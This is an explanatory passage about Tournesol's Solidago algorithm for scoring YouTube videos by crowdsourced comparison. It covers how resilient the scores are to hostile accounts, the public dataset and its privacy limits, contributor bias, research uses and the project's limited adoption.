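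When a video has many contributors, the spring has little effect, and the forces balance at the score that has a fifth of the voting rights below it. Statisticians call this point the 0.2 quantile, and the version with a spring is a regularized quantile. A video that 85% of contributors love and 15% detest gets a score typical of its admirers, but if 25% detest it, its score is typical of its critics. Tournesol therefore favours videos that few people dislike over videos that a majority loves but a sizeable minority dislikes, which is a cautious policy for videos that an algorithm might show to millions of people.

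(One equation in the 2024 paper prints the upward and downward strengths the other way round, which would favour divisive videos. The proof in the appendix has them in the order given here. The software's tests fit that order too: with half the scores at −1 and half at 1, the 0.1 quantile comes out near −1.)

Solidago also reduces the influence of a contributor whose score is uncertain. In September 2023, Faucon proposed a code change, GitHub's *[solidago] feat*, so that the uncertainty above a score could differ from the uncertainty below it. One of its tests uses the example of someone who has lost a game to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The loss shows that the player is not vastly better than Carlsen, but the player could be arbitrarily bad. Similarly, a video that loses a comparison at full strength might be slightly too weak or terrible, and a single margin of error would hide the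 difference. Faucon asked Hoang to confirm how to calculate the range, so the design was at least partly joint.

### How much protection this gives

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated communities in which hostile users had preferences opposite to everyone else's, using 100 random seeds. A tighter limit on each person's influence made the scores harder to corrupt but less accurate, because it also limited honest users. The test has limited bearing on the platform because it combined scores with a median, which treats praise and criticism alike, instead of the 0.2 quantile the platform uses. The simulated attackers also did not target particular videos, whereas a real attacker would probably concentrate on a few.

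Tournesol's published settings suggest that an attacker with a swarm of untrusted accounts would do much better at burying videos than at promoting them. Assume that the accounts' scores are certain enough to count in full. If no one else has scored a video, the accounts share voting rights of 2 and can pull upwards with a force of 0.5, which gives a displayed score of only 5. If they attack a video that ten fully trusted users scored 2, their combined voting rights are 3, all pulling down against an upward force of 2.5, and the displayed score falls from 24 to −5. Three accounts would be enough, because the cap would allow each of them a full voting right. A video needs at least fourteen fully trusted admirers to guarantee that no such swarm can push it below zero.

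A hostile minority can't control Tournesol's results in general, but it can suppress videos with small followings. Suppression may be the lesser danger for a platform that wants to avoid recommending harmful videos, but it would matter a great deal to a journalist whose investigation had few supporters and a powerful opponent.

A captured email domain would do more damage than untrusted accounts. If a hundred fully trusted contributors scored a video 2, for a displayed score of 89, untrusted accounts could lower the displayed score to 79 at most. Thirty accounts from a hacked university would each count in full and could lower it to −45. The guarantees would still hold, because they limit influence in proportion to trust and the software would have given all thirty accounts full trust. The system's security therefore depends on the people who maintain the list of domains noticing the capture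 in time.

Resilience prevents a few people from moving the result far from what the others think, but it doesn't help if the trusted contributors are sincerely wrong. The low quantile offers some protection, since a well-informed fifth of contributors can lower the score of a video that spreads a popular error, but an ill-informed fifth can just as easily lower the score of an accurate video about vaccines. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues considered giving more voting rights to experts on technical subjects and to groups that are underrepresented on the platform. Under Solidago's default settings, voting rights depend only on trust and privacy.

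A video isn't directly penalized when most people have never compared it, but a small audience limits how high it can score. Each fan adds at most 0.025, and a displayed score of 71 takes at least forty fans. Contributors from outside a video's community may also dislike it, and they need only slightly more than a fifth of the voting rights to prevail.

Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on X (formerly Twitter), uses past ratings to infer which raters tend to disagree with each other, and publishes a note only when raters from different sides find it helpful. A thousand like-minded accounts therefore can't publish a note by themselves, even if every one belongs to a real person. Tournesol has no equivalent test. If nine tenths of its trusted contributors shared a political outlook, videos that favored that outlook could score very well, because there would be too few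 opponents to make up a fifth.

But an attacker can also fake agreement across sides by rating like an opponent for a while before the vote that matters. Waiting for agreement is also a problem when a false post does most of its damage within hours. Tournesol can wait longer, since a good lecture is still worth recommending a year later. It could adopt the idea while keeping its identity checks, for instance by requiring approval from contributors who usually disagree before it recommends a video on a contested subject.

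## The public dataset, its uses and its limits

Tournesol publishes its code and a downloadable dataset, so anyone can try combining its contributors' judgments differently. According to Hoang and colleagues' August 2023 description of the data, each judgment records the contributor, the two videos, the criterion and a whole number from −10 to 10. Someone who compares two videos on three criteria therefore produces three entries. The dataset also includes scores calculated by Tournesol's software.

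In 2021 the data carried a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, as long as they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Hoang and colleagues also asked reusers to avoid purposes such as targeting advertisements, especially for products that harm contributors or humanity, and to take care not to give contributors a reason to lie. For example, if a company paid video makers according to raw individual scores, some contributors might exaggerate to help their favourites, and everyone using the data would then receive those false judgments. The licence doesn't require reusers to follow either request, so Tournesol relies on their goodwill.

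### What stays private

Contributors decide video by video whether to rate publicly or privately, and a comparison is public only if the contributor rated both videos publicly. A contributor who marks one sensitive video private therefore keeps every comparison they made with it out of the public dataset. Hoang and colleagues offer this choice because people may face retaliation for praising a video that criticises their government, employer or colleague. But outsiders can't audit the hidden judgments, which still affect the public scores. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, so a researcher studying videos about politics will mostly see the opinions of people who felt safe expressing them.

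A private judgment can still affect a video's displayed score. Under Solidago's default settings, a video judged by only one person, in private, would have a displayed score of about 1 if that person clearly liked it and −5 if they clearly didn't. The person wouldn't be named, but a colleague might guess who it was.

The standard protection is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result that nobody can confidently infer one person's data from it. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Mehestan, showed how to add this protection with noise proportional to the most that one voter can change a score. Tournesol did not offer it as of September 2024. The noise would make the scores of obscure videos less accurate. Tournesol limits each voter's effect on a score to 0.1, so at a common privacy setting (ε = 1) the noise would average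 at least 0.1, while ten enthusiastic contributors can raise a video's score only to 0.25.

The entries also lack the response times and slider movements that Tournesol records for research on volitions. Contributors can choose whether to state their degrees, expertise and demographic details, and they can keep these private too.

### Wider but not deeper

By August 2023, over 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos, and they were adding over 2,000 comparisons a week. In September 2024, *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) reported over 190,000 comparisons, more than 35,000 videos and over 10,000 active users. The increase of 53,000 comparisons in about 13 months averages roughly 900 a week, less than half the earlier rate. The later figures may predate the paper by some time, which would explain part of the difference, but growth had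 probably slowed.

Both sets of figures work out to about 20 comparisons per contributor and 10 or 11 per video, counting each comparison once for each of its two videos. The dataset had grown to cover more videos but contained little more information about each one.

The dataset's English-language coverage is thinner than its overall size suggests. According to *Tournesol (English)*, a Lemmy forum run by users of the platform, Tournesol had 11,683 English videos around September 2024, about a third of the total. Most of the others are probably French. In each of two weeks that summer, contributors compared 40 English videos for the first time, and fewer than ten of those were new releases.

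### What the 2021 analysis means for a researcher

Hoang and colleagues analysed the early data in 2021 and found that a few contributors had made most of the comparisons, while most had made very few. Tournesol limits the influence of its most active contributors on its scores, but the raw comparisons are not adjusted in this way. A model trained on them could therefore appear to predict human judgment when it has mainly learned the tastes of a few enthusiasts. A fairer test would be to leave all of some contributors' comparisons out of the training data and check whether the model can predict those people's choices.

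Hoang and colleagues also drew a network with a line between any two videos that someone had compared. It had a dense centre, but many videos were only weakly linked to the rest. These links matter because scores for two videos that nobody has compared directly depend on chains of comparisons through other videos. If every comparison has an independent error of the same size, a chain of four has twice the error of a direct comparison. If there is no chain, nobody can tell from the comparisons which video is better. On the Lemmy forum, one active user reported making about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos, around half of which nobody else had compared, so the "collective" scores for those videos reflect only that user's opinion.

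Researchers who work with individual scores can also distort their results by rescaling each person's scores separately, so that everyone's lowest is 0 and highest is 1, and then averaging them. Allouah and colleagues proved that reasonable methods of this kind can fail to recover even unanimous preferences when people score different items. In an example adapted from theirs, everyone agrees that four videos deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2, but half the voters score only the first three and the other half only the last three. Rescaling and averaging gives 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1. The middle gap is four times as wide as the outer ones, although it should be only twice as wide, and adding more voters of the same two kinds wouldn't correct this.

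Most of Tournesol's criteria were only weakly correlated in 2021, but reliability, clarity and resilience to backfiring risks overlapped considerably, as did importance and encouraging better habits. A researcher who added up all the criteria would therefore count some qualities more than once. The overlap would also make it hard to tell which of these criteria best explains why contributors recommend a video.

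The correlations were weaker among the top tenth of videos. Hoang and colleagues expected this because of Berkson's paradox. A video that is weak on one criterion can reach the top only by being strong on others, so selecting the best videos hides the tendency of good qualities to occur together. Contributors mostly choose videos they already think are good, so the whole dataset may have a milder version of the same problem, and a correlation found on Tournesol might not hold for YouTube in general.

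More than 50 videos were also "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other video beat them on every criterion. Hoang and colleagues saw this as evidence that it is useful to let users set their own weights for the criteria, as Tournesol does. However, with ten criteria, a video needs to do well on only one to avoid being beaten on all ten, so Pareto-optimality is weak evidence that a video is good.

The calculated scores should be used with more caution than the comparisons. In 2021, video rankings were sensitive to the software's settings, partly because some videos had far more ratings than others. It is also unclear which settings the platform used later. In the summer of 2024, the Lemmy forum listed an English video with a score of 30 from four contributors. Under the default settings published that September, four people could not raise a video above 10. The median described in the August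 2023 version of the paper would allow up to 37, so the live platform may still have used a rule like that. If so, praise counted as much as criticism, and pushing a video down the rankings would have been harder than under the published defaults. Anyone reusing the scores should first find out which rule produced them.

### Who contributes

Hoang and colleagues expected young, technically minded men to be overrepresented, as often happens in online volunteer projects. They considered correcting for this by giving underrepresented groups more voting rights, but the voting rights in the 2024 paper do not depend on demographics. They do not appear to have published a measurement of the imbalance.

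Reweighting would solve part of the problem, but it would make the results less precise. Suppose that 90 men and 10 women rate a video, and that Tournesol gives each group half of the total weight. Each woman then counts nine times as much as each man. By a standard formula, the result is about as precise as one from 36 people with equal weights. It would also still depend on which women volunteer, and they may differ from other women in much the same way that Tournesol's men differ from other men. Reweighting would also make Tournesol less secure, because contributors report their own demographic details and an attacker could gain influence by claiming to belong to an underrepresented group.

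When VentureBeat raised the problem of bias in crowdsourced ratings in 2022, Hoang acknowledged it but argued that crowdsourcing was still a sensible replacement for YouTube's system, which favours advertising views over almost everything else. That is a reasonable defence of Tournesol as a source of recommendations, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what the public thinks, because an unrepresentative sample can still produce better recommendations than YouTube's.

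### Research with the data

The most substantial published analyses of the judgments come from Tournesol's own researchers, mainly in the 2021 study and the 2024 *Solidago* paper. For the *Solidago* paper, Hoang and colleagues ran the software on real contributors' comparisons with different settings and plotted the resulting distributions to see which settings produced usable scores. After the software had put everyone on a common scale, many scores were still more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. The researchers therefore set the scale to suit about 90% of the scores and accepted that the rest would be extreme. They chose settings that spread out the scores of heavily compared videos and gave individual scores a similar distribution once a contributor had compared a video at least three times.

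This made the scores easier to read, but it could not show that they were accurate, because nobody knows a YouTube video's true score. Researchers have therefore tested accuracy on simulated data. For example, Fageot and colleagues did so in 2025 for predicting the scores of videos that a contributor has never compared, and in 2026 for combining ratings with comparisons.

Researchers could still use the real data to test whether the gains that Fageot and colleagues found in simulations carry over to people. They could hide all of a contributor's comparisons involving one video and see whether a model predicts them from the same person's opinions of other videos on that channel. This test wouldn't require true scores.

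Independent research using the dataset seems to be scarce. In *Script for dataset*, Florent_S (2024) provided a Python program that downloads and combines data from Tournesol and YouTube, but reported no findings. The dataset's size may partly explain the scarcity. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues thought that predicting people's judgments from video captions would probably require a larger database. They also hoped the data would help make language models more ethical, which was still on their list of future work in August 2023.

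### Reach

People can see the results on Tournesol's website or through its browser extension, which adds the project's recommendations to their YouTube home page even without a Tournesol account. In August 2023, the website and extension together showed the recommendations to over 7,000 users. The developers have also built a mobile app and a Twitter bot, though Tournesol's public code repositories list the bot as archived.

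Tournesol was still active in 2026 and updated its Firefox extension on 7 May. About ten days later, that version had 1,707 users. The Chrome version had about 3,000 in early June, according to the tracking site ExtScope, which showed a fall of 1,000 over the previous 30 days. ExtScope appears to round to the nearest thousand, so the real fall could have been much smaller. By these counts, the two versions together had fewer than 5,000 users, while people were already watching a billion hours of YouTube videos a day in 2019. No large platform is known to use Tournesol's scores, so adoption remains an obstacle, as Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi described.

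Tournesol has mature software but too few users. In several weeks, no new English video had enough comparisons to be recommended, so posts on the Lemmy forum promoted an older one and asked readers to share their favourites. This shortage can sustain itself, because viewers who want recent videos have little reason to return, and without returning viewers the new videos don't get compared. In their extension's description, the developers say that the research requires "a very large panel of citizens" and ask readers to join. In 2021 the team hoped to make contributing easier by suggesting pairs of videos that people had recently watched and whose comparison would be informative. Quick ratings might also help.

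Nobody appears to have measured whether Tournesol changes what people watch or believe. In 2023, Hoang and colleagues listed measuring its impact as future work. A year later, they reported that several active users saw a significant improvement in how the new software interpreted their judgments, but they had not surveyed users systematically.

Tournesol could fairly easily run an experiment through the extension. With users' permission, it could switch its recommendations on for a random half of them and off for the rest, then compare what the two groups watched. If all 4,700 or so users took part, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations, a small effect. The participants would all have chosen to install the extension, so the result might not apply to ordinary YouTube viewers.
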